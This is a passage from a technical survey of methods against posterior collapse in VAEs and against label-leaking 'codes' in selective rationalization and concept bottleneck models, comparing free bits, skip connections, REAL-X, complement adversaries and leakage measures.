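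Deep networks can have several stable solutions, so annealing β may lead training to a different one, but it doesn't do so reliably. Razavi and colleagues tried many lengths of linear schedule with a powerful image decoder, and each time the KL term collapsed as β approached 1. For text, *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* (2019) also concludes that annealing alone is not enough. *Improve Variational Autoencoder for Text Generation with Discrete Latent Bottleneck* (2020) warns that annealing schedules might also hurt the model's fit to the data. In the Penn Treebank results, cycles that end at β = 1 did not hurt the fit, but they improved it only very slightly.

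### Free bits

Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow*, wanted a remedy that didn't depend on a schedule. They divide the latent variables into *K* groups and charge each group the larger of its KL divergence and a floor λ:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \max\big(\lambda,\ \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(q(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,p(z_j))]\big)$$

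The averages are over a batch of training inputs. The penalty for a group that uses less than λ nats is still λ, so reducing the group's information to zero would not lower the penalty. This minimum changes the optimum, and the objective stays the same throughout training.

Kingma and colleagues tried floors from 0.125 to 8 nats on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Floors between 0.125 and 2 nats improved the score by more than 0.1 bits per pixel. A positive floor also led a network with 24 layers of latent variables to use more of those layers.

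The table below shows how a floor of 0.25 nats per direction affects the linear example. The last column shows how far the ordinary ELBO falls below its best value.

| Variance | Nats at the ELBO optimum | Nats at β = 0.5 | Nats with the floor | ELBO lost to the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | 1.04 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The floor does not change the strong direction and raises the other two to exactly 0.25 nats. This is a mistake for the weakest direction, because the model's fixed noise already has more variance than the data there. Using the code as well raises the variance of the generated data from 1 to 1.31, when the true value is 0.8. Dai and colleagues counted switching off unneeded dimensions as a harmless form of collapse, and a floor prevents that too.

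How the directions are grouped matters as much as the size of the floor. If all three directions shared a single floor of 0.25 nats, their combined KL term of 0.78 nats would exceed it and the floor would have no effect. The objective also has a kink where the KL term meets the floor. Razavi and colleagues found the objective hard to optimise and sensitive to its settings.

A floor on the KL term also doesn't guarantee that the code carries information about the input. Suppose the encoder returns a Gaussian with mean 0.71 and variance 1 for every input. Its KL divergence from the prior is 0.25 nats, but its code carries no information about the input. With a free-bits floor of 0.25 nats, this encoder scores the same as one that returns the prior, because neither improves reconstruction. The floor removes the penalty on the first 0.25 nats, but only the reconstruction term rewards the encoder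 for using them to encode the input. That reward is weaker when the decoder has another source of information.

### Changing the decoder

Another group of remedies changes which models the network can represent. *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* restricts the decoder of an image model to a small window of neighbouring pixels:

$$p(x \mid z) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid z,\ x_{\mathrm{window}(i)})$$

A decoder that sees only a small window of earlier pixels can predict texture but not the shape of an object, so the code has to carry information about shape. If the decoder instead sees a coarse, shrunken version of the earlier pixels, the code has to supply the fine detail. This gives a researcher some control over what information the code carries, as well as how much. But the researcher must know in advance which information is worth having, and a restricted decoder may fit the data less well. In Razavi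 and colleagues' comparison, the method needed about 2.95 bits per colour value on CIFAR-10, against 2.92 for a similar decoder with no latent code. Hiding some of the preceding words serves the same purpose in text models, though Fu and colleagues note that hiding too many can degrade performance.

Skip connections strengthen the link to the code without taking anything away from the decoder. Dieng, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Avoiding Latent Variable Collapse with Generative Skip Models*, feed the code into every layer of the decoder instead of only the first:

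$$h^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(W_h\, f(h^{(l)}) + W_z\, z\big)$$

Here *h*⁽ˡ⁾ is the state of layer *l*, *f* is the layer's usual computation, σ is a nonlinear function, and *W*_h and *W*_z are learned weights. On handwritten digits with a nine-layer decoder and 20 latent dimensions, mutual information rose from 6.55 to 7.80 nats, the number of dimensions in use rose from 8 to 13, and the ELBO improved slightly. With a one-layer decoder, there was no difference.

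Dieng and colleagues also state a theorem that a decoder with skip connections has at least as much mutual information between data and code as the same decoder without them. As stated, this can't be true for all weights. If the main path of a one-layer decoder computes *z* and the skip connection adds −*z*, the two cancel, so the output carries no information about the code. Removing the skip connection restores the information. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem, but their results on text are weak. On the Yahoo corpus, skip connections alone raised the KL term from 0.005 to 0.34 nats, with one of the code's 32 dimensions in use.

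They worked much better when combined with a method that refines the encoder's output for each text over several optimisation steps. The combination used all 32 dimensions and reached a mutual information of 7.5 nats, compared with 5.0 for refinement alone. The KL term was 15.1 nats, about twice the mutual information, so the KL term can be much larger than the amount of information a code carries. The ELBO also fell, from −327.5 to −330.3. Refinement is slow too, and in Fu and colleagues' experiments it took 472 seconds per pass through the data, against 30 for ordinary training.

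A decoder can also be made invertible, meaning that different codes always produce different output distributions. By Wang, Blei and Cunningham's theorem, this rules out complete collapse of the exact posterior, but not near-collapse. In the linear example, a decoder that multiplies the code by 0.01 is invertible, but with a noise variance of 1 its output carries only about 0.00005 nats of information about the code.

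### Committing to a minimum rate

Razavi and colleagues leave both the ELBO and the decoder alone and choose a prior that the encoder can't match. Their data are sequences, such as the rows of an image, with one set of latent numbers per step. Under the prior, each latent number is α times the previous one plus noise. The encoder treats the steps as independent. Independent Gaussians can't equal correlated ones, so for a sequence of *n* steps the KL divergence of each latent dimension is at least

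$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(n-2)\ln(1+\alpha^2) - \ln(1-\alpha^2)\big]$$

For 32 steps and α = 0.5, the minimum rate is about 3.5 nats. A researcher can choose a minimum rate and solve for α, which is much easier than finding the β that produces that rate.

The method reached 2.83 bits per colour value on CIFAR-10 while storing roughly 30 bits per image in the latent code. Its decoder without a latent code reached the same score. Without the minimum rate, the KL term of the same kind of network fell to almost zero within a few thousand steps and never recovered. On news text, the method scored 3.58 nats per token (a word or part of a word), slightly worse than a plain language model's 3.55.

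The minimum rate doesn't guarantee any information, because the encoder reaches δ exactly when it returns the same distribution for every input, with all means at zero. The method works because the KL term is at least δ whatever the encoder does, and encoding information about slowly changing features raises it only slightly further. The formula for the KL term shows how slightly. If a feature stays constant over a long sequence, each of the first few nats of information about it adds only about (1 − α)²/(1 + α²) nats to the KL term. That is 1 for an uncorrelated prior, 0.2 at α = 0.5 and 0.006 at α = 0.9.

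Discrete codes hold the rate constant. In *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) keep a codebook of *K* learned vectors and replace the encoder's output with the nearest one. The encoder gives probability 1 to that entry and the prior gives 1/*K* to each, so the KL term is log *K* for every input. It therefore has no gradient and no longer pushes the code towards being empty. Choosing the nearest entry has no useful gradient, so they copy the decoder's gradient straight to the encoder and add two loss terms that pull the encoder's output and the chosen entry together.

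This model scored 4.67 bits per colour value on CIFAR-10, close to the 4.51 of a comparable continuous VAE. With a powerful pixel-by-pixel decoder and only three entries from codebooks of 512, or 27 bits per image, it still preserved the layout of rooms in frames from a video game environment. But the KL term is log *K* even if the encoder picks the same entry every time and the code carries no information. The information in the code can't exceed the entropy of the chosen entries, so a researcher has to measure how often the encoder uses each one. Razavi and colleagues also point out that a constant rate can't give complicated inputs more bits than simple ones.

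van den Oord and colleagues also tried a softer version, in which the code starts out continuous and gradually becomes discrete. The decoder always learned to invert the softening, so no real quantisation took place. A pair of networks trained together had found a way around the limit on their channel, much as an explainer and reader do when they develop a private code.

### Recommendations from 2025 and 2026

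Liu and Wang (2025), in *Doubly Robust Conditional VAE via Decoder Calibration*, recommend estimating the decoder's noise level carefully during training, which they describe as an implicit form of KL annealing. For VAEs that generate an output for a given input, they report better results than earlier methods on synthetic and real data. In the linear example, β and the noise variance have interchangeable effects on the best weight and encoder, so noise that starts low and rises acts like a rising β. This fits the digit experiments of Lucas and colleagues, where far fewer dimensions collapsed when the learned noise started low.

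Li, Cheng and van der Schaar (2026) remove the KL term altogether in *A Study of Posterior Stability in Time-Series Latent Diffusion*. In latent diffusion, a separate model learns to generate codes by reversing a gradual addition of noise. This model can learn whatever distribution the codes have, so the encoder no longer needs to keep them close to a Gaussian. On two real datasets, the researchers found that the code's influence on a standard decoder faded almost exponentially along the series. Even when they shuffled the observations, which removed most of the connection between neighbours, the decoder relied on the latest observation to predict the next one.

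To discourage this, they add noise to a code until almost nothing of it remains and penalise the decoder if it still predicts the data well. They report that the code keeps its influence and that the generated series are better than those of earlier methods. However, the penalty alone doesn't guarantee an informative code. An encoder could return the same distinctive vector for every input, and the decoder could predict from past observations when it receives that vector and predict badly otherwise. This would satisfy the penalty even though the code carried no information about the data. Removing the KL term does more to prevent this, since the objective no longer penalises information that helps prediction.

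### Information without meaning

None of these remedies trains an opponent to search for cases where the code fails. Dieng and colleagues mention methods that replace the KL term with an adversarial regulariser, but that regulariser keeps codes close to the prior, as the KL term did, and doesn't look for failures. Preventing posterior collapse probably doesn't require an adversary, because the code is empty on every input and average measurements reveal this. The claim that only adversarial pressure works is therefore false for uninformative explanations.

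The remedies affect how much information a code carries, but have much less influence on what the code means. Renumbering the entries of a codebook doesn't change any score, provided the decoder uses the new numbers. Rotating a Gaussian code doesn't either, if the encoder can represent the rotated distributions and the decoder reverses the rotation, yet each latent number may then mix several properties that used to be separate. In the two-valued experiment from *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, training on a target rate recovered the hidden variable almost perfectly, but only up to relabelling.

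In practice, small codes often hold something recognisable. When van den Oord and colleagues compressed speech, the reconstructions kept the words but changed the intonation. They learned this by listening, since the training objective does not measure it. Dieng and colleagues trained a classifier on their codes and found that skip connections raised its accuracy on digits from 97.2% to 98.1%. Such a classifier learns from labelled examples what each region of the code stands for, so it would do just as well with a private code, as long as the code was consistent. Razavi and colleagues' best codes for classification reached 68% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a better likelihood did not always bring better accuracy.

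## Explanations that select part of the input

Selection methods explain a prediction by showing the part of the input that supports it. A selector (the explainer) takes the whole input and picks a few words or pixels, and a predictor (the reader) predicts the label from those alone. Both networks train together to make the predictor accurate, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the selection small. Tao Lei and colleagues introduced this design for text in 2016, where it is called selective rationalization, and most later methods extend it. These methods usually fail by developing a private code, in which the selector's choices signal the label to the predictor without showing the evidence for it. They seldom produce empty explanations, the counterpart of posterior collapse.

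### How the two networks arrive at a code

The design is appealing because the predictor receives only the selected words, so the others can't influence it directly. But the selector reads the whole text, and its choice of words can convey information about the ones it leaves out. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) calls this degeneration and gives a simple example. The selector predicts the label, then selects the first word of the text if the label is 0 and the last word if it is 1, so the predictor can get the label from the word's position alone. In another example, the selector highlights a full stop in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones.

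Their experiments on beer reviews show that predictions can become more accurate while explanations get worse. They built a selector that first predicts the label from the full text and then uses that prediction to choose words. When the selector was limited to 10% of the words, accuracy rose from 82.1% with Lei's design to 87.1%, almost the 87.6% of a classifier that reads the full text. Precision, the share of selected words that human annotators had also marked, fell from 86.1% to 68.4%. For one review of a cloudy beer that "looks pretty gross", this selector chose a full stop, the word "looks" and two instances of "no".

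Jethani and colleagues' proof that such a code needs only one feature per input assumes that the input determines the label exactly. They also proved a version for uncertain labels. An input with *D* features has 2^*D* possible selections, and the predictor can map each one to a probability, such as "70% positive". Twenty features give about a million selections, so the predictor can output finely graded probabilities without using any feature values.

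Their other construction is subtler, because every feature it shows is relevant. Suppose the sign of one feature decides which group of other features determines the label. The selector can show only the group that applies. The predictor can infer the sign from the group shown, so it predicts just as well without the deciding feature, and the size penalty favours leaving that feature out. Jethani and colleagues give a medical example. When a patient with chest pain has an abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, cardiac imaging best predicts whether the patient will die, but when the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The explanation would show the cardiac scan or the X-ray and omit the blood test that determined which one was relevant.

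The researchers tested this on three synthetic datasets where the deciding feature matters for every input. L2X included that feature for 24% to 62% of inputs, and INVASE, a similar jointly trained method, included it for 38% to 47%. The theory predicts 0%. They attribute the difference to imperfect optimisation in INVASE and to L2X selecting a fixed number of features, which left room for extra ones.

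Ellinson and colleagues extended the proof in 2026 to real-valued outputs and any number of classes. Their version also holds whether or not the branches use different groups of features. It assumes only that the output depends on which range some feature falls in, as when a café's profit depends on different drinks above and below 20°C. If a selector that always shows the temperature is changed to hide it on warm days, the predictor learns that a missing temperature means a warm day. It predicts as well as before from a smaller selection, so the changed selector and predictor score better than the original pair.

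The selector can do this with whichever range is most common, so a better-scoring pair exists that omits the feature at least as often as that range occurs. With two equally likely ranges, that is at least half the time. In tests, INVASE identified the deciding feature on about 51% of inputs and L2X on about 58%. Adding the feature back wherever INVASE missed it would have raised the share of relevant features found from between 83% and 90% to over 99%, so this omission explains nearly all of INVASE's misses. The omission rate can also be much higher than half. INVASE identified the deciding feature only 6% of the time when every pair of features had a correlation of 0.1.

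Soft attention, which weights words instead of selecting them, has the same weakness. In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021) added four meaningless tokens, "A" to "D", to every film review and let a model attend only to these tokens and the first five words. On the training data, one version of the model put 68% of its attention on "A" in positive reviews and 93% on "B", "C" and "D" in negative ones.

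### Interlocking

A poor selection can also persist when the selector and predictor share no code. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) analyses one such trap, called interlocking. If the selector starts out choosing an uninformative sentence, the predictor learns to predict from that sentence as well as it can and learns nothing about the better one. When the selector then tries the better sentence, the predictor does badly on it, so training pushes the selector back to the uninformative one.

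Their example has two sentences, of which the first is more informative. The numbers are losses, so lower is better:

| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best outcome is a loss of 1, but from the bottom right corner neither network can improve by changing alone.

They also proved that this is a general feature of the objective. Let π be the probability of picking sentence 1. For a fixed predictor, the expected loss is π times its loss on sentence 1 plus (1 − π) times its loss on sentence 2, which is a straight line in π. If the predictor always adapts fully to the selector, the loss at each π is the value of the lowest line there. The lower edge of a set of straight lines is concave (it bulges upwards), so its low points are at the ends. With the two predictors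 in the table, the lines are 20 − 19π and 2 + 8π, which cross at π = 2/3. A selector that starts out picking the good sentence 60% of the time therefore drifts towards never picking it.

To provoke the trap, they trained the predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review before normal training. That sentence usually describes appearance, but the task was to explain aroma ratings. They measured quality by F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of the annotators' words that the selector found). After 20 rounds of this pre-training, Lei's design still picked the first sentence in 80% of reviews, and its F1 was 11. After 10 rounds, it mostly escaped the trap, and its F1 was 62.

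In a second test, on ratings of palate (how the beer feels in the mouth), they added a comma or a full stop to the start of each review, and the choice of mark matched the label 75% of the time. Lei's design picked the first sentence in every review. Its F1 was 0.6, but its accuracy was still 80.0%. Their own method, A2R, had an F1 of 47.9 and an accuracy of 82.8%, so accuracy differed by less than three points between a useless explanation and a fairly good one.

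A2R relieves interlocking without an adversary by adding a second predictor that sees all the sentences, weighted by the selector's probabilities. This predictor can learn from sentences that the selector rarely picks, as long as their weights are not zero. The selector learns from the second predictor's loss, plus a penalty for disagreement between the two predictors. Only the ordinary predictor is used after training. On unmodified beer reviews, F1 rose from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate. It hardly changed for appearance, which showed no severe interlocking. However, A2R failed completely in one of the harder pre-training tests.

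### An adversary that reads the rest of the text

For degeneration, Yu and colleagues had turned to an adversary in 2019. Their argument is that a selector which passes on a full stop must leave the telling words outside the selection, where another network could find them. Write *X* for the text, *R* for the selected words, *R*ᶜ for the rest, *Y* for the label and *H* for uncertainty, measured as entropy. They ask for a selection that is short, has few separate pieces, and satisfies

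$$p(Y \mid R) = p(Y \mid X), \qquad H(Y \mid R^c) \ge H(Y \mid R) + h$$

The first condition is that the selected words are enough to predict the label, which codes easily satisfy. The second is that the remaining words leave the label more uncertain than the selected words do, by at least a margin *h*.

To enforce the second condition, they train a complement predictor to guess the label from the unselected words. If *L*ₚ is the ordinary predictor's loss and *L*_c the complement predictor's, the selector minimises

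$$L_p + \lambda_g \max(L_p - L_c + h,\ 0)$$

plus the penalties on length and number of pieces. The selector thus cooperates with one predictor and works against the other. They proved that a selection meeting all the conditions is a global optimum of this loss, although that doesn't guarantee that training will find it. The complement predictor can also see where the gaps in the text are. This is how it would defeat the three-bit code from the first section, in which the position of the missing bit gives away the answer.

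On beer reviews, the adversary repaired most of the damage done by the selector that knows the label:

| Selector | Adversary | Accuracy, 10% of words | Precision, 10% of words | Recall, 20% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei's design | No | 82.1 | 86.1 | 80.0 |
| Lei's design | Yes | 83.5 | 86.5 | 85.2 |
| Knows the label | No | 87.1 | 68.4 | 59.6 |
| Knows the label | Yes | 86.2 | 85.7 | 79.4 |

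People also guessed the sentiment from the unselected words alone. With the words left over by Lei's design, they guessed right 63.5% of the time and called the words insufficient in 43.5% of cases. For the selector with both changes, the figures were 58.0% and 54.0%. Chance accuracy is 50%, so neither method removed all the evidence.

The researchers got less favourable results when they retested the adversary in 2021. Adding it to Lei's design lowered F1 from 72.8 to 68.2 for appearance and barely changed it for aroma (65.9 to 66.7) or palate (51.0 to 50.3). On film reviews, F1 rose from 24.1 to 28.0. The large gains in 2019 came from a selector that was unusually prone to codes, and the selector in the retest did not receive the label.

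One objection to the complement adversary is that it favours redundant features over complementary ones. Suppose that features A and A′ are identical and match the label 80% of the time. Features C and D are useless separately, but together they predict the label correctly 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to those of A. The selector can pick three features. If it picks C, D and A, the predictor reaches 90%, but the adversary reaches 80% using A′. If it picks A, A′ and C, the predictor reaches only 80%, but the adversary has only D and can only guess.

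Now let the score be the predictor's accuracy, minus one point for each point its lead over the adversary falls below 30. The first selection scores 90 − 20 = 70 and the second scores 80. The second selection wins, and it contains one feature twice and only half of a pair. C is there only to make D useless to the adversary, and a person reading the explanation could not know that.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants all the evidence for a label will want the repeats. This applies to the film reviews, where annotators marked many phrases that each reveal the sentiment, and that is where the adversary helped in the retest. The adversary won't help someone who wants to know which features work together.

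### Training the predictor on random selections

Jethani and colleagues left the unselected features alone and changed what the predictor learns from. In their method, REAL-X, the predictor *q* trains on selections *r* that include each feature with probability one half, whatever the input:

$$\max_q\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid m(x, r))\big]$$

Here *m*(*x*, *r*) is the input with everything outside *r* masked. The selector then looks for small sets of features from which this predictor gets the right label. As in the three-bit example, the predictor gets no information from the position of a selected feature.

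A predictor trained this way can also be used as a test, called EVAL-X, that scores the selections of any method. One alternative is to run the original model on the masked inputs, but its output means little because these inputs are unlike anything it saw in training. Another is to retrain a model on the selected features. This avoids that problem, but the new model can then learn the code.

An experiment on handwritten digits measured each method's accuracy twice, once with the method's own predictor and once with EVAL-X. BASE-X is a control that uses the same optimiser and penalty as REAL-X but trains its two networks jointly.

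| Method | Accuracy with own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to guessing. The most informative comparison is between the last two rows, which differ only in how the predictor is trained. In some images, BASE-X signaled a 1 or a 7 by selecting very few pixels or none. INVASE's low score seems to have another cause, since it selected mostly the same pixels for every digit.

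The EVAL-X scores are less decisive than they look, for two reasons. First, REAL-X trains its selector against the same kind of predictor that later scores it. Second, nearly all random selections from a 784-pixel digit image contain between 340 and 440 pixels, so the network that scores a single-pixel selection was almost never trained on one so small. Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X gave similar results to separate models trained for each subset of features, but it is impossible to train a separate model for every subset of 784 pixels.

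But evidence that doesn't rely on EVAL-X also favors REAL-X. REAL-X picked the deciding feature on every input in the three synthetic datasets, though it picked slightly more irrelevant features than INVASE. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, where 1 is best, and BASE-X came second with 2.29.

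### The dispute over leakage in REAL-X

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*, argue that REAL-X still leaks. They say a selector leaks if, given the visible values, knowing which features it selected changes the probability of the label or of the hidden features. They prove that a selector avoids this only if the probability of each selection depends on nothing but the values that selection shows.

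They tested existing methods on ten random bits, with a label equal to the square of *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃*x*₄ + … + *x*₉*x*₁₀. For a problem this small, linear programming can closely approximate the lowest error that any leak-free method could reach at each selection size. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all had lower error than this, which is possible only with leakage. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features.

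REAL-X can leak even though its predictor never learns from the selector, because the selector can learn when the predictor's default guess is right. For example, suppose the label is the sum of two fair bits. A predictor trained on random selections guesses 1 when it receives no bits, because that is the average. The selector can therefore show nothing when the sum is 1 and both bits otherwise. Predictions are then perfect with one bit shown on average, whereas without leakage the predictor would need both bits every time. With squared error as the loss, this is the best strategy at any penalty below 0.25 per bit.

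This also explains why Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as free of leakage two years after Oosterhuis and colleagues reported the opposite. Ellinson and colleagues mean, correctly, that the predictor can't decode the pattern of blanks. Oosterhuis and colleagues also forbid the selector from using hidden values to decide what to show. The two positions are consistent, but the second definition is very strict. Under it, the selector couldn't highlight "awful" in a review on the grounds that the rest of the review is harmless, because that choice depends on words outside the selection.

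Oosterhuis and colleagues offer a method that meets their definition. It reveals features one at a time, chooses each new one using only the values already revealed, and never hides one again. The first choice is therefore the same for every input, which they accept as an unintuitive but apparently unavoidable consequence of the definition. Despite this restriction, on the three synthetic datasets with a deciding feature, the method picked that feature every time and predicted unseen data better than REAL-X. It was also more accurate than REAL-X on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing when both methods selected the same number of features.

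Under the stricter definition, leakage is also possible in Hide&Seek, the method of Ellinson and colleagues that fills hidden features with random draws. They argue that leakage is impossible if the draws follow the true distribution given the visible features, but this holds only if the selector's choice doesn't depend on the hidden values, which is the condition that Oosterhuis and colleagues derived. Suppose one feature is a fair bit unrelated to the label. When the label is 1, the selector keeps the bit if it is 1 and hides it otherwise, and a hidden bit gets a fresh random value. The predictor then receives a 1 with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. If the selector does the reverse when the label is 0, the bit predicts the label 75% of the time. In the experiments, Hide&Seek picked the deciding feature almost every time, so the selector doesn't seem to have learned to leak the label this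 way.

### Attacking the predictor

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a code can start even when the data contain no misleading correlations, because the selector creates them. Suppose full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but an untrained selector happens to pick one in 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones. If the classes are equally large, a review with a selected full stop has a 60% chance of being positive. The predictor learns this correlation, and training then rewards the selector for strengthening it.

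To illustrate the problem, they trained a predictor on a random tenth of each review. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, while a predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments. This is weak evidence for their account, because the first predictor had probably memorised its training fragments. As they acknowledge, it did much worse on new reviews.

Their remedy is stronger than this demonstration. A second selector, the attacker, picks words from each text that make the predictor give a wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review. The predictor is then also trained to assign equal probability to every class when it sees the attacker's selection. The attacker succeeded very often against Lei's design, but only about half the time after this additional training.

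The attack also improved the selections. With 10% of words selected, F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8 on beer appearance and from 33.5 to 47.1 on hotel service. F1 rose in all nine beer settings tested with Lei's design, though in one by only 0.9 points. Adding the attacker to a stronger recent method raised F1 by 0.2 to 6.9 points. All the text results come from a single random seed, so the small gains mean little, though the consistency of the gains across settings is more convincing.

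The attacker can't distinguish a code from real evidence. It may select a complaint from a positive review, which lowers the predictor's confidence in real complaints. Liu and colleagues show that this effect has a limit. If praise appears at least as often in positive reviews as in negative ones, the predictor still gives the positive label at least 75% probability when its input is praise. In the worst case, half of its examples of praise come from the selector with the label "positive" (100%) and half come from the attacker with a target of 50%, so the average is 75%.

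### Adversaries and random selections compared

No study here tests REAL-X and the 2019 adversary on the same data. The nearest comparison is by Bai and colleagues, who tested three remedies on a version of L2X whose selector also receives the output of the model it explains. The first trains the predictor on random masks and then freezes it. The second reweights the training examples by *P*(*y*)/*P*(*y* | *m*), so that an example counts for less when its mask *m* makes its label *y* easy to guess. The third is AIL, an earlier method that uses adversarial training to make selected features more predictive than unselected ones. The table shows how often the explained model gives the same output from the selected features as from the whole input.

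| Remedy | IMDB films | Yelp reviews | Digits 3 and 8 | Pullovers and shirts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 77.8% | 94.9% | 85.3% |
| Random masks | 97.1% | 99.0% | 66.3% | 89.4% |
| Reweighting | 94.3% | 87.7% | 99.8% | 95.4% |
| Adversary (AIL) | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 97.8% |

On text, random masks did almost as well as the adversary. On images they did worse, and on digits they did much worse than no remedy. Bai and colleagues' explanation is that a few random words often reveal the sentiment of a review, while a few random pixels reveal little about an image, so the predictor learns slowly from random masks on images. The adversary's lead is hard to interpret, because AIL also uses the explained model's gradients and the other methods don't. The measure also feeds masked inputs to the original model, a practice Jethani and colleagues advise against.

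Random selections do not always cause the failure on digits either. Ellinson and colleagues also used 3s and 8s, and of the five methods they compared, only REAL-X and Hide&Seek consistently picked out the left-hand arcs that distinguish an 8 from a 3. REAL-X had more trouble with strongly correlated features. On credit-card data with artificial labels and a deciding feature, it had a lower F1 than INVASE on two of three tasks (66 against 74, and 52 against 62), even though INVASE is prone to codes.

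So removing codes from selections doesn't require an adversary. Random masks removed them on text and on the synthetic data, and reweighting worked better than the adversary on digits. But adversaries have a practical advantage when useful selections are tiny compared with the input, because the predictor can concentrate on the selections that actually occur.

None of these remedies prevents a selector from selecting only one side of a mixed review, as in the first section's example, where it passes on "nice" and leaves out a complaint. A predictor trained on random selections interprets "nice" correctly and answers "positive". The complement predictor receives the complaint and answers "negative", which raises its loss and so counts in the selector's favour. Liu and colleagues' attacker may pick out the complaint, but the predictor can only respond by giving complaints less weight. The step-by-step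 method of Oosterhuis and colleagues does rule out choosing "nice" because of a complaint that stays hidden, but its first choice has to ignore the input.

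## Concept bottlenecks that carry hidden information about the label

A selector chooses which words to show, so it can turn that choice into a code. A concept bottleneck model removes that choice because a researcher writes the list of concepts, such as "has a hooked bill". The network gives each concept a score between 0 and 1, then predicts the label from those scores alone. The encoder computes the scores and is the explainer, while the head turns them into a label and is the reader. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in its current form in 2020. It is usually tested on CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with labels for features such as bill shape.

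A person can read the scores to see why the network chose a species, and can also correct them. If the encoder misses a hooked bill, an expert can set that score to 1 and rerun the head, which researchers call an intervention. Both uses require each score to represent only the concept it is named for. In practice, scores often carry extra information, a problem called leakage.

### A code in the decimals

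Suppose two equally common species both have a visible wing in every photograph. The encoder gives "wing present" a score of 0.91 for the first species and 0.93 for the second. A person correctly reads both scores as "wing present". The head predicts the second species whenever the score is above 0.92, so it is always right, even though the presence of a wing doesn't distinguish the two species.

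The usual joint training rewards this. As Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe it, training minimises

$$\lambda \times \text{concept loss} + \text{label loss}$$

An encoder that gave every bird a score of 0.92 would have a concept loss of 0.08338 nats, and the head could only guess the species, at a label loss of 0.69 nats. Giving one species 0.91 and the other 0.93 raises the concept loss to 0.08344 nats and lets a steep enough head bring the label loss close to zero. A larger λ pushes both scores towards 1, but the head can still distinguish the species from scores of 0.998 and 0.999. In the experiments of Parisini and colleagues, raising λ reduced leakage but did not eliminate it, and very large values could make the model worse at predicting labels.

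Intervening on the concept score erases the hidden information about the label. When an expert correctly confirms the wing concept and sets its score to 1, the head predicts "second species" for every bird, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

Parisini and colleagues found the same pattern in trained models. They compared two models on computer-generated images of solid shapes, one trained with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both scored 100% on concepts and labels. When they replaced every concept score with the true concept value, the first model's label accuracy stayed at 100% and the second's fell to about 33%. Concept accuracy can't detect this kind of leakage because it depends only on which side of 0.5 each score falls.

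### Measures of leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information about the label *y* that the predicted concepts *ĉ* hold beyond the true concepts *c*:

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

In the wing example, knowing the true concept leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species and knowing the score leaves none, so the leakage is one bit. Leakage can be estimated by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true and predicted concepts, then comparing their losses. In tests on synthetic data, the estimates depended on the type of classifier, and some were negative, even though true leakage cannot be.

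Parisini and colleagues instead compute a score for each concept *i*, called concepts-task leakage:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Concepts-task leakage is 1 in the wing example, its highest possible value. The other measure, interconcept leakage, is positive when two predicted concepts share more information than the true ones do, as when the score for "hooked bill" also reveals the colour of the wing. Across eight datasets, the correlation with the accuracy lost under full intervention ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for concepts-task leakage and from 0.41 to 0.86 for interconcept leakage.

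Because CTL measures one concept at a time, it can miss a code spread over several. If the species depended on whether the last decimals of two scores matched, as in the XOR example, neither score would reveal anything about the species on its own, and both would have a CTL of zero. Makonnen and colleagues' measure would detect the code if the classifier could learn it.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measure hidden information about the label by how much better a linear classifier predicts the label from the predicted concepts than from the true ones. They start with the concepts least related to the label, repeat the comparison as they add more, and average the gaps on a scale from 0 to 1. In an invented example, the score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team in the photograph, which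 helps the model guess the person's gender.

On celebrity photographs, a standard model trained on human concept labels had a leakage of 0.41. Four designs that took their concept labels from vision-language models, which match images with text, ranged from 0.42 to 0.99. But on CUB, the standard model had more leakage (0.10) than those four (0.01 to 0.02), so the ranking of designs depends on the dataset.

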